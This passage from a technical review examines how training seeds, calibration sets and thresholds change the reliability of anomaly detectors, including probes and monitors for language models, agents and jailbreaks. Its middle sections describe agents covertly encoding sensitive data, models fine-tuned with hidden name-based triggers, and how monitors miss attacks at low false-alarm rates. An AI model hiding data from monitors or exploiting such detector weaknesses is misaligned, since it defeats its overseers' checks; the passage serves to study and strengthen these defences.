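|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nearest neighbours (features) | 14.9 / 50.0 | 7.7 / 24.1 | 5.2 / 14.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance (features) | 6.3 / 23.0 | 6.8 / 21.5 | 2.6 / 8.3 |
| Highest class probability (outputs) | 1.1 / 3.3 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 11.8 / 35.7 |
| Energy (outputs) | 1.5 / 4.8 | 0.4 / 1.3 | 7.5 / 23.2 |

On images of house numbers, the nearest-neighbour detector ranked anywhere from first to last among seven methods, depending only on the classifier's seed. The choice of test images can't explain this, because the AUROC varied by only about one point when Szyc and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and drew 100 different sets of anomalous images.

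Szyc and colleagues suggest that class boundaries are easy to learn consistently, while the distribution of the features is not. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, but the ResNet represents each image with about 2,000 numbers, which leaves little data for modeling the distribution. This would explain why the feature-based detectors were the unstable ones on photographs. However, they didn't test this explanation, and their text results don't fit it well. On news articles, the highest class probability varied most and the Mahalanobis distance least. An owner therefore can't assume that a detector based on a classifier's outputs is the safer choice.

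When results vary this much, comparisons between methods become unreliable too. Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022), in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, evaluated five methods in 1,000 simulations per dataset. Each simulation chose the normal classes at random and trained a new classifier. They then repeatedly drew five results per method, mimicking a published comparison of five runs, and recorded which method had the best average. Three of the methods each had a substantial chance of ranking first. On one dataset, with a measure based on precision and recall, each of the five ranked first more than 15% of the time.

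The choice of classes accounts for only some of this variation. When Kirchheim and colleagues kept the classes fixed and trained on handwritten digits with 100 seeds, the AUROC still varied considerably. They also found that random noise was often harder to detect than photographs of unfamiliar objects, even though the noise looks much less like the training data.

In a related talk, *On Challenging Aspects of Reproducibility in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Kirchheim, Filax and Ortmeier (2022) plotted results from 21 training runs with error bars for several sets of anomalies. They recommend repeating the training with different seeds and testing on many kinds of anomaly, since good results on one kind may not hold for another.

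### A detector that barely varied

Luo and colleagues designed their image detector to avoid the identical shortcut. A network pretrained on ImageNet turns each product photograph into a grid of features. During training, the detector shuffles some blocks of the grid, and a second network learns to restore the original. Copying the shuffled input would not reproduce the original grid. The anomaly score is the difference between the original features and the restored ones.

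The detector was trained with four seeds on MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of industrial product and material. The AUROC is the average over all 15 kinds.

| Training data | AUROC with each seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---:|
| All products together | 96.6, 96.6, 96.5, 96.7 | 0.08 |
| One product at a time | 99.1, 99.1, 99.1, 99.1 | 0.00 |
| Four images of one product | 91.9, 91.8, 91.7, 91.8 | 0.08 |

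In the last two rows, each of the four seeds covers 15 separately trained copies, one per product, for a total of 60 copies per row. If a single copy had lost 30 points, its seed's average would have fallen by two points, but no average moved by more than 0.2. Failures that large must be rare for this detector, at least on this benchmark. Four copies alone would have been too few to show this, because if 12% of copies failed, as three of the 25 GDN copies did, four runs would include no failure 60% of the time.

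Smaller changes are still possible. A three-point drop for one product would lower the average by only 0.2 points, but an owner who inspects only that product would notice the drop.

### What might make a detector stable

An easy benchmark leaves little room for variation, since a detector with an average AUROC of 99.1 can't improve much. This may explain the complete lack of variation in the middle row, but not the similar stability at 91.8. The steadiest detectors of Szyc and colleagues weren't near the maximum either. The energy score, for example, averaged an AUROC of 87.8 on CIFAR-100 images, with a standard deviation of 0.4.

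*Frozen pretrained features* are a more plausible reason. In the detector of Luo and colleagues, every copy receives the same features for a given image, and only the restoration network changes with the seed. Szyc and colleagues trained their image classifiers from scratch, so each seed produced different features. Their text classifiers started from a pretrained BERT, but training changed the whole network, and the AUROC varied by up to 36 points. Starting from a pretrained network is therefore not enough, and keeping it frozen may matter more. None of these studies tested this by training the same detector with frozen and with unfrozen features over many seeds.

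Lu and Yan provide some direct evidence on labelled anomalies. When they used test labels to choose each run's checkpoint, the average standard deviation across seeds fell from 2.7 points to 1.9. Choosing with normal graphs alone reduced it only to 2.4. But the 1.9 figure is optimistic because they used the same labels to choose the checkpoint and to measure the result, so the spread on new anomalies could be larger.

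The *training task* may also matter. Shuffling raised the average AUROC of Luo and colleagues' detector by 8 points when the detector learned all products together. It is unknown whether shuffling also makes the copies more alike, because the comparison without shuffling used a single seed.

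## Detectors that monitor AI models and agents

Detectors that read a language model's activations usually keep that model frozen and train only a small part on top. If frozen features make a detector stable, these detectors should vary little with the seed. Some do, but stability also seems to depend on whether the detector learns from labelled failures.

### Probes and anomaly detectors

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads activations from a language model and predicts something about the text or the model's behaviour, such as whether an answer is false. The simplest kind is a logistic regression, which turns the activations *h* into a probability:

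$$p(h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here *w* holds one weight per activation, and *b* is a constant. A developer labels a set of answers as true or false, then adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for the false answers and low for the true ones. Probes add little computation because the language model already computes the activations.

The probe trains on labelled failures, so strictly speaking it is not an anomaly detector. Anomaly detectors train without labelled failures, whether their input is activations, as in Naagarajan and Streif's agent monitor, or records of agent runs, such as the number of steps and which earlier steps each step depends on. A developer can still put either a probe or an anomaly detector at the same gate.

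Labelled failures should make retrained copies more alike, just as one recorded fault helped to choose between copies in the thermometer example. Fitting a logistic regression probe with the usual penalty on large weights is also a convex problem, as with the one-class SVM, so different starting weights lead to the same probe if training runs for long enough. The seed still matters if it decides which examples go into the training set. If a probe has hidden layers, different starting weights can also lead to different probes.

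### Probes on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In *MIRAGE*, Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) built a logistic-regression probe to catch agents that secretly encode sensitive data, for example in the first letters of successive lines. They tested the probe on each of nine kinds of encoding in turn, after training it on the other eight. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the monitored models, with its standard deviation over three seeds.

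| Monitored model | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.997 | 0.001 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.975 | 0.006 |

The weight vectors *w* from different seeds also pointed in almost the same direction, less than four degrees apart.

The Mistral figure is the most informative of the three, because a probe with an AUROC of 1.000 cannot vary upwards. But it is an average over nine encodings, and if all the variation came from one of them, the AUROC for that encoding would have a standard deviation of 9 × 0.006, or about 0.05. Revankar and colleagues report the AUROC for Mistral's weakest encoding, which hides the data in a reworded story, for only one seed, and it was only 0.762.

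The results depended far more on the monitored model than on the seed. On harmless requests about encoding, the false-alarm rate was 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, 18.8% for Mistral-7B and 100% for Phi-3.5-mini. Yet the probe for Phi-3.5-mini had an AUROC of 1.000 on all nine encodings with all three seeds. An owner who replaces the monitored model can't assume the old probe's error rates still apply, even if that probe was stable across seeds.

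Probes that perform equally well on familiar data can also behave very differently on unfamiliar data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict how reliable a language model's answers are. They scored each probe by how much average answer quality rises when the answers it rates least reliable are rejected. A perfect probe scores 1 and a random one 0. The table shows results for short answers from Llama-3.1-8B.

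| Method | Same dataset as in training | Another dataset, same task | Datasets from a different task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small network on middle-layer activations | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Attention-based probe, one layer | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Attention-based probe, two layers | 0.63 | 0.15 | −0.27 |
| Probability the model gave its own answer | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The three probes score the same on familiar data, but the last one does worse than chance on a different task. These probes differ in design rather than seed, but two copies of one design trained with different seeds could also differ this way. An owner should therefore compare retrained probes on unfamiliar tasks too, preferably one dataset at a time. Each figure in the table averages three test sets.

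### The claim that seeds cause 80% of the instability

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning is *unfaithful* if the model did not reach its answer that way. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) compares six detectors of unfaithful reasoning on 14,996 pieces of reasoning derived from 750 questions. It attributes over 80% of the detectors' instability to random seeds and the rest to changes in the input.

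In one study, researchers measured how often a detector changes its verdict after an edit that should make no difference, such as a paraphrase or a translation. They also trained each detector four times, with different starting weights and data orders, and measured how often the copies disagreed about the same piece of reasoning. They attributed this amount of the instability to seeds and the rest to the edits.

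An appendix instead describes the seed as re-sampling the same piece of reasoning. If that means the language model wrote the reasoning again, the detector received a new input, and a different verdict would not show that the detector is unstable. The main text is more specific, so the "seed" probably means the detector's starting weights and data order.

Even on that reading, the headline figure fits only one of the six detectors.

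| Detector | Verdicts that changed | Due to seeds | Due to edits | Share due to seeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mentions of planted hints | 31.0% | 9.3% | 21.7% | 30% |
| Responses to altered reasoning | 28.0% | 8.4% | 19.6% | 30% |
| Probe on activations | 25.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 30% |
| Classifier on mixed features | 27.0% | 8.1% | 18.9% | 30% |
| Steadiness of attention | 28.2% | 23.2% | 5.0% | 82% |
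| SIFT, their own detector | 10.2% | 2.8% | 7.4% | 27% |

Across all six, seeds account for about 40% of the changes. Four detectors have a share of exactly 30%, which is odd because separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely. Mohammad and colleagues don't explain the match.

The subtraction has a deeper problem. A change of verdict after an edit is a difference between two verdicts from one trained copy. Both verdicts come from the same training seed, so disagreement between copies can't be a part of it. A second appendix gets around this by redefining the total as the share of cases with either kind of change:

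$$\Pr(\text{either})=\Pr(\text{seed})+\Pr(\text{edit})-\Pr(\text{both})$$

The two parts then add up to the total only if almost no case changes in both ways. For the attention detector, the paper reports that 0.03% of cases did. If the two kinds of change were independent, about 1.2% of cases (23.2% × 5.0%) would change in both ways, nearly 40 times as many. The real overlap should be even larger, because both kinds of change are most likely when a score is close to the threshold.

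The paper's breakdown of the seed effect also doesn't match its totals. It splits the effect for the attention detector into dropout (9.8 points), starting weights (8.2), data order (6.1) and a setting called attention temperature (4.1). These should add up to the 23.2 points due to seeds, but they add up to 28.2, the detector's total instability. SIFT's four sources likewise add up to its total instability, 10.2 points. Averaging four copies of the attention detector also reduced its instability only from 28.2% to 24.1%, a small drop if seeds caused most of it.

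The 80% figure is therefore not a usable estimate. The disagreement between copies is easier to interpret. Copies of the activation probe disagreed on 7.5% of cases, even though their AUROC had a standard deviation of only 0.008 over four seeds. But the 7.5% is one of the figures behind the identical 30% shares, so another experiment needs to confirm it.

### When a frozen probe receives different numbers

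A probe's classifications can change even if it is never retrained, because rounding in the language model's activations depends on the server's batch size and number format. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured this effect on 768 probes for three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The probes recognised spam messages or the sentiment of film reviews. Khatri trained each probe with a batch size of 4 and one number format, froze it, and then ran it on the same inputs with other batch sizes and formats.

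| Comparison | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---:|
| 32-bit numbers, only the batch size differs | 0 of 201,960 |
| Activations at the end of the prompt, all settings | 0.076% |
| Activations during the answer, same text in both runs | 0.12–0.15% |
| Activations during the answer, different text | 12.9% |

At the end of the prompt, both runs have read the same text, and about 760 verdicts per million prompts would change. The larger figure in the last row comes from the language model, not the probe. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the answers then diverge. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size put the two runs on different words by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. Khatri did not measure beyond that token, so divergence would probably be greater for gates that read long answers.

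The changes went about equally in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the share of verdicts that changed was two to nine times the change in accuracy.

Nearest-neighbour detectors may be more sensitive than these probes. When only the batch size changed in bfloat16, an input's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change overlapped by about 95%. Khatri did not test how many verdicts this difference would change. Khatri also did not retrain the probes with other seeds, so none of these figures include seed variance.

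### Anomaly detectors for models with a hidden trigger

Researchers rarely have natural examples of a language model that behaves well until some cue appears, so they train models to behave this way. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about topics such as arithmetic and geography. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to apply a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob.

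The detectors were fitted only to activations from easy questions with Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with names from both groups, none of which had appeared in the fitting data. An earlier version of the task had only one name per group, so a detector could succeed by detecting that "Alice" was absent from the prompt. With more names, detection became harder on many datasets and easier on only one.

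The detectors included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor. No detector worked for every model and task. For Llama, the average AUROC was below 0.8 on every dataset outside arithmetic, and often close to 0.5. Results from the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97, so mostly the same datasets were hard for both.

Neither score uses random numbers, so most of the seed variance in this set-up would come from fine-tuning the language model. Fine-tuning failed to produce the faulty behaviour in Llama on three datasets and in Mistral on two, and Johnston and colleagues excluded those combinations. Detection generally worked better for Mistral than for Llama, but without several fine-tuned copies of each, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the models rather than the particular copies.

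Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations, because an attacker can train a model to disguise them. Their detector needs a small set of trusted inputs and works as follows:

1. Make many small random changes to the language model's weights.
2. After each change, record the model's loss on every trusted input and on the new input, using the answer that the unchanged model gave to the new input.
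3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted input.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

If the model handles the new input the same way as the trusted ones, the same weight changes should raise or lower the loss on both. A hidden trigger relies on other parts of the model, so the loss on an input containing one moves more independently. The method had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several kinds of hidden trigger in language models, including some that activation-based detectors missed.

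This detector has a random part in the score itself. A frozen copy can therefore give the same input two different scores unless the owner fixes the seed for the weight changes. For *m* independent changes and a true correlation *r*, the standard error of one estimated correlation is roughly

$$\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt m}$$

With *r* = 0.5 and 100 changes, the estimated error is 0.075. The actual error would probably be larger, because the method builds each change on the previous one, so the changes are not independent. Averaging over a larger number of trusted inputs removes only part of the error, because all the inputs share the same weight changes.

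Neither paper mentions repeated runs with other seeds when describing its method. Such a test would be easy for Keenan and colleagues' detector because it requires no retraining. An owner could score the same inputs several times with fresh weight changes and count how many verdicts differ.

### Failed coding-agent runs

Zhao and colleagues did repeat their experiments, and they compared detectors with and without labels on the same data. Their benchmark includes 376 finished runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of software problems for coding agents, and exactly half of those runs failed. They represent each run as a graph in which each step is a point, connected by lines to the earlier steps it depends on.

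Four of the detectors are neural networks that detect unusual graphs without using labels. A fifth graph network is trained on labelled successes and failures.

| Detector | Seeds | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| DOMINANT | 20 | 0.631 | 0.164 | 0.553–0.710 |
| AnomalyDAE | 20 | 0.488 | 0.149 | 0.417–0.560 |
| CONAD | 20 | 0.596 | 0.099 | 0.549–0.644 |
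| GAAN | 20 | 0.774 | 0.091 | 0.730–0.817 |
| Supervised graph network | 5 | 0.824 | 0.007 | 0.814–0.834 |

The unsupervised detectors' results vary 12 to 22 times as widely as the supervised detector's. A copy of DOMINANT one standard deviation below the average has an AUROC of 0.467, so it ranks failed runs as slightly more normal than successful ones.

Two differences in method affect this comparison. For the supervised network, the seed also changes how the data are split, which should add variation. But the benchmark scores supervised detectors by five-fold cross-validation, so each seed's result averages five trained copies. If those copies vary independently, the standard deviation for a single copy is √5, or about 2.2, times the one in the table. Even with this adjustment, the unsupervised detectors' scores would spread about five to ten times as widely.

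A single training run of GAAN had the highest AUROC on this part of the benchmark, 0.850. That is higher than the supervised network's score, but GAAN averaged only 0.774 over 20 seeds. The top run is less than one standard deviation above that average, so if the results are normally distributed, about one run in five would score at least as high. Someone who trained GAAN once and got 0.850 could have concluded that labels are unnecessary.

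Five seeds were also too few to estimate DOMINANT's mean AUROC reliably. The mean changed by more than 0.10 when Zhao and colleagues went from five seeds to 20. With a standard deviation of 0.164, the mean of five runs has a standard error of 0.164/√5, or 0.073, so two five-seed experiments would often differ by more than 0.10.

Run length may explain part of the instability, though nobody has tested this directly. In this collection, failed runs tend to be shorter than successful ones, and GAAN gave shorter runs higher anomaly scores, with a rank correlation of −0.74 between score and number of steps. When Zhao and colleagues compared only runs of equal length, GAAN's mean AUROC fell to 0.652 and its standard deviation rose to 0.169, although this comparison rests on just 262 pairs of runs. A detector without labels cannot learn whether short or long runs are more likely to be failures,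 so a copy that gives short runs higher scores will do well on this collection, while one that gives long runs higher scores will do worse than chance.

Results on tau-bench, a second collection in which agents handle airline and retail requests, are consistent with this. Length is a weak predictor of failure in these runs, and the four unsupervised detectors had mean AUROCs of 0.513 to 0.523, with standard deviations of 0.023 to 0.042. Their scores varied much less than on the coding runs, but only because every copy performed close to chance.

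Owners without labelled failures can use ECOD for the coding runs. ECOD is a classical detector that checks how extreme each simple measurement of a run is. It uses no random numbers, so its results do not vary with the seed, and its AUROC of 0.765 is almost the same as GAAN's average.

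## Setting the alarm threshold

Most comparisons between seeds so far use the AUROC, which ignores the threshold. A gate's error rates can differ between copies even when the AUROC hardly changes.

### The same ranking with a different false-alarm rate

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a detector that reads a language model's activations and estimates the probability that its answer is harmful. Like a probe, it learns from labelled answers, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector. For Qwen3-8B, they trained three copies of the detector, each with a different seed, on each of two collections of answers. Every copy flagged answers that scored above 0.5. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds.

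| Collection | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard | 0.975 ± 0.001 | 3.5% ± 1.3% |
| S-Eval | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 6.1% ± 2.8% |

The copy behind the main WildGuard results flagged 5.0% of 1,441 safe answers, or about 72. The mean across all three copies was 3.5%, so the other two must have flagged about 40 each on average. Switching to one of them would cut false alarms by almost half but let more harmful answers through. Judging from the published F1 scores, the first copy missed about 10% of harmful answers and the other two about 17% on average. The F1 score barely moved (0.838 ± 0.004), so an owner would not have noticed the change from either summary measure.

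The seeds in this experiment also changed which answers the detector trained on. But all three copies used the same component to sort activations into recurring patterns, so retraining the whole system might produce more variation.

A shift in the scores can change which inputs a detector flags without changing its AUROC. If a new copy scores every input 0.1 higher than the old one, the inputs stay in the same order, so the AUROC is the same. But with the threshold at 0.5, the new copy also flags every input that the old one scored between 0.4 and 0.5. Setting a new threshold for each copy corrects for such a shift.

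A new threshold can't correct changes in the order of the inputs near the threshold, and the AUROC may barely register those either. Let *D*(*a*) be the detection rate (the share of anomalies caught) at a false-alarm rate of *a*. The AUROC is the average of *D* over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1:

$$\text{AUROC}=\int_0^1 D(a)\,da$$

AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so those below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the average. A detector that catches no anomalies at those rates and all of them at higher rates has an AUROC of 0.999, but it is useless for a gate whose false-alarm rate must stay below 0.1%.

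*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case almost as extreme. The paper tests detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 reference prompts and passes the result to an isolation forest. For one family of attacks on Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%.

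On another model, Mistral 7B, MTK caught anywhere from none to all of the same family of attacks depending on the seed, while its overall AUROC changed relatively little. The range was just as wide when Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only the reference prompts. They also found that, among about 50 seeds, the one in MTK's published code had the highest mean AUROC for three of the four monitored models and the second highest for the fourth.

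The same thing happens in factory inspection. Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, used three seeds to choose the normal images used to fit and calibrate a detector. Across the seeds, the AUROC varied by only about 0.006, but the detector caught between 15 and 29 of 33 small defects.

### A threshold that depends on one score

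In an earlier paper, *MA-VAE*, Correia, Goos and colleagues (2023) used a variational autoencoder to find faults in tests of electric-car powertrains. They wanted very few false alarms because each one could stop a test bench, so they set the threshold at the highest anomaly score in the validation data, which contained only normal test drives. The table shows the results for three seeds.

| Seed | Faulty drives caught | Precision-recall area | F1 with the threshold used | F1 with the best threshold |
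|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 55% | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The precision-recall area summarises performance over all thresholds, and it differed little between the copies. With the best threshold, the third copy would have matched the first. Correia and colleagues therefore attribute the differences in the share of faults caught to the choice of threshold. (The best threshold is only a benchmark here, since finding it requires labelled faults.)

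Using the highest score makes the threshold depend on a single drive. If one copy reconstructs an unusual normal drive badly, its threshold rises and it misses more faults. A threshold at the tenth-highest score would be less sensitive to any one drive.

### How the calibration sample moves the false-alarm rate

Even if the detector never changes, the threshold depends on which normal inputs happen to be in the calibration set. Suppose an owner has *n* calibration inputs, sets the threshold at the *k*th largest of their scores, and flags anything above it. The distribution of the true false-alarm rate, meaning the rate over all future normal inputs, follows in three steps:

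1. For each calibration input, let *U* be the share of all normal inputs that score higher. This is the false-alarm rate the gate would have if the threshold were at that input's score.
2. A random normal input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of normal inputs. If there are no ties, *U* is therefore uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
3. The *k*th largest score has the *k*th smallest *U*. The *k*th smallest of *n* independent uniform numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1.

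The result is

$$\text{false-alarm rate}\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{k}{n+1},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{k(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}$$

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) gives this result for anomaly detectors. It belongs to conformal prediction, a set of methods that use held-out data to guarantee error rates. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) proves an equivalent result using the same uniform numbers.

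With *n* = 1,000 and *k* = 10, the mean is 10/1,001, or about 1.0%. The standard deviation is √(10 × 991/(1,001² × 1,002)), or 0.31%. The table compares these values with those for other calibration sets with the same 1% target.

| Calibration inputs | *k* | Mean | Standard deviation | Range that covers 95% of calibration sets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 0.99% | 0.98% | 0.03–3.62% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.00% | 0.31% | 0.48–1.70% |
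| 10,000 | 100 | 1.00% | 0.10% | 0.81–1.20% |

If a gate checks 100,000 normal inputs a day, the middle row corresponds to between 480 and 1,700 daily false alarms. When the false-alarm rate is small, its standard deviation is about 1/√*k* of its mean. With *k* = 1, the rule Correia and colleagues used, the standard deviation is as large as the mean.

This error doesn't average out while the gate is in service. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that the rate varies between calibration samples but is fixed once calibration is complete. A gate frozen with a true rate of 1.7% keeps that rate until it is recalibrated or its inputs change.

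Comparing retrained copies may not reveal an error in the threshold either. If ten copies use the same 1,000 calibration inputs and rank them similarly, their thresholds will all be too low or all be too high. The copies could agree closely and all have a false-alarm rate near 1.5%. When the owner also redraws the reference set, the scores also change, which adds to the uncertainty.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

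The calculation assumes that calibration inputs and future normal inputs are *exchangeable*. This means that every ordering of them is equally likely, so the scores can't be used to tell which inputs came from the calibration set. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states its version of the Beta result for such draws, and step 3 above also relies on independent draws from one source.

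The assumption can fail if users start asking different questions or a plant changes its product. It can also fail if the detector trained on the calibration inputs, because it will probably give them lower scores than new ones, which makes the threshold too low. Related inputs are another problem, because 1,000 readings from the same hour contain less information than 1,000 from different days. Deng advises treating related images, such as those from one production batch, as a single unit.

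Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much the wrong calibration data can raise the false-alarm rate. They calibrated MTK for a 5% rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the monitored model. They estimated that chance alone would push it above about 9% only one time in 20. Calibrating on equally small samples of real prompts gave lower rates, so the excess came from the kind of prompt rather than the number. One reason is that MTK's reference set also contained Dolly prompts, so other Dolly prompts got low scores.

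Recalibrating on about 1,000 real prompts lowered the false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but the higher threshold also let more attacks through. On Llama 2, the average share of attacks caught fell from 97% to 57%. The earlier figure was high partly because the gate was raising far more false alarms than intended.

### Three rules for choosing a threshold

An owner who retrains a detector needs a rule for setting each new copy's threshold. The table compares three.

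| Rule | What stays the same | What can vary between copies |
|---|---|---|
| One score threshold for all copies | The score above which the gate flags an input | The false-alarm rate and the miss rate |
| A new threshold for each copy at a fixed false-alarm rate | The share of calibration inputs flagged | The threshold, the miss rate and, through sampling error, the true false-alarm rate |
| A threshold that bounds the risk with stated confidence | The limit and the maximum chance of exceeding it | The threshold, the miss rate and how far the true false-alarm rate is below the limit |

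Garg and colleagues used *one score threshold* for every copy, which makes sense only if a score has the same meaning in each. The false-alarm rates on WildGuard show that a score of 0.5 did not mean the same thing across copies, even though it represents a probability.

Setting the threshold to give a fixed false-alarm rate corrects for shifts in the scores. How close the actual rate comes to the target depends on the size of the calibration set, and the Beta distribution describes this relationship.

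*Bounding the risk* explicitly allows for sampling error. Schirmer and colleagues compare two versions of this approach for monitoring a language model's output. They count a safe answer as one false alarm if it triggers the monitor at any point, so checking an answer 50 times doesn't produce 50 separate error rates.

The weaker version bounds the false-alarm rate only on average over possible calibration sets. If the monitor flags a share *R̂* of *n* safe calibration answers, the owner chooses the most sensitive threshold for which

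$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

where ε is the limit. With 1,000 answers and a limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most nine, because (9 + 1)/1,001 is just under 1%. This puts the threshold at the tenth most suspicious score, as in the worked example above. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that a guarantee of this kind controls only the mean of the Beta distribution. For any one calibration set, the true rate still has a 46% chance of being above 1%.

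The stronger version limits that chance, for example to 5%. Deng shows how to do this with an exact calculation. The true false-alarm rate exceeds ε only if fewer than *k* calibration inputs are among the highest-scoring share ε of all normal inputs. When there are no ties, the probability of this is

$$\Pr(\text{rate}>\varepsilon)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{n-i}$$

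If the threshold is the *k*-th largest score among 1,000 normal inputs, the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds a 1% limit is 6.6% for *k* = 6 and 2.9% for *k* = 5. An owner who wants to keep that chance below 5% therefore has to use the fifth-largest score. The average false-alarm rate is then only 0.5%, and the stricter threshold will usually miss more anomalies. Schirmer and colleagues found the same trade-off with a different bound. In their tests on mathematical problems, the version with the weaker guarantee caught more incorrect answers.

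Small calibration sets can't support strict limits on the false-alarm rate. Even with the threshold set at the highest calibration score, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1% requires at least 299 normal inputs, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

The stronger version still allows some failures. Deng applied it to photographs of magnetic tiles, with 150 calibration images and a 10% limit on false alarms. Five of six combinations of detector and data split had false-alarm rates between 4.8% and 9.2% on new images, but the sixth had 12.3%. Each combination had up to a 3% chance of exceeding the limit, so one failure in six is somewhat unlucky but not surprising. The guarantee also covers only the copy the owner calibrated. Predicting the error rates of future copies requires intervals across training runs.

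None of these rules keeps the miss rate constant. The detector that caught between 15 and 29 of 33 defects already used the stronger rule, and its false-alarm rate averaged 6.8%, below the 10% limit. An owner with labelled anomalies can bound the miss rate in the same way, and Schirmer and colleagues describe how. But the bound applies only to anomalies like the labelled ones, and a new kind of attack may not resemble them.

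If the owner retrains the gate and too many false alarms would be harmful, the stronger bound is the safest choice. The owner should then measure the miss rate of each new copy, because retraining may have changed that rate a lot.

### When a detector misses everything with every seed

Blakely's plant study used 11 detectors and five seeds, and measured detection at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% (about three false alarms a day). It covered a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The tests added synthetic attacks, such as a slowly drifting sensor or a replay of old readings, at four levels of severity.

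The two detectors that varied most on the real plant were an autoencoder and NTS-NOTEARS, a causal detector that learns how the sensors influence one another. Blakely calculated the standard deviation of the AUROC over the five seeds for each of 36 combinations of attack and severity.

| Detector | Average standard deviation | Largest standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.071 | 0.203 |
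| Autoencoder | 0.039 | 0.125 |

The other three detectors that varied had averages of 0.019 or less.

At the 0.1% false-alarm rate, the detection rate seemed to vary much less across random seeds than the AUROC did. Blakely compared the two measures for the six detectors with a random step in their design, across 216 combinations of detector, attack and severity. The median standard deviation was 0.0089 for the AUROC and 0.0000 for the detection rate.

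Much of this apparent stability is a floor effect. In 63 of the 216 combinations, the detector caught nothing with any seed. A detection rate can't fall below zero, and it doesn't rise until some anomalies cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10 and every anomaly scores 2 with one seed and 8 with another. The scores have changed a lot, but the detection rate is zero both times. (Two of the six detectors also had the same AUROC with every seed, which lowers both medians.)

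Blakely then looked only at the 71 combinations with a median detection rate above 5%. Their median standard deviations were similar, at 0.0062 for the AUROC and 0.0047 for the detection rate. The typical combination was therefore fairly stable, but in 31 combinations the standard deviation of the detection rate was above 0.06.

The floor matters more on the real plant because the detectors caught less there. At the second of the four severity levels, the better of the two neural detectors caught more than 10% of the disturbed readings in only four of nine attacks. On the simulator, it caught at least 89% in two of seven attacks. When readings were replayed, even the best detector of each type had a median detection rate of 0.00 on both processes. In a table that listed only standard deviations, this failure could look like one of the most reproducible results.

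A stability report should give each detection rate with its standard deviation and separately count the cases in which every copy caught nothing. It should also state the number of seeds, because five seeds can reveal large variation but can't rule it out.

Blakely set the thresholds on the detectors' training data, so the false-alarm rate on new readings may be higher than 0.1%. Checking that limit with 95% confidence would take at least 2,995 independent normal readings. At one reading every 30 seconds, a plant collects that many in just over a day. But successive readings are rarely independent, so the owner would need to collect data for longer.

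## How many runs to make and what intervals to report

Blakely's five seeds were too few to rule out large variation. The number of runs needed depends on what the owner wants to know. Each extra run improves the estimate of a recipe's average performance, but it doesn't reduce the variation between trained copies.

### The average over runs and the spread between them

Suppose *S* runs give the miss rates *x*₁ to *x*ₛ, with mean *x̄*. The sample standard deviation *s* measures how far single copies typically are from the mean. The standard error (SE) measures how far the mean itself may be from the average over all possible runs:

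$$s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{S-1}\sum_{j=1}^{S}(x_j-\bar x)^2},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{s}{\sqrt S}$$

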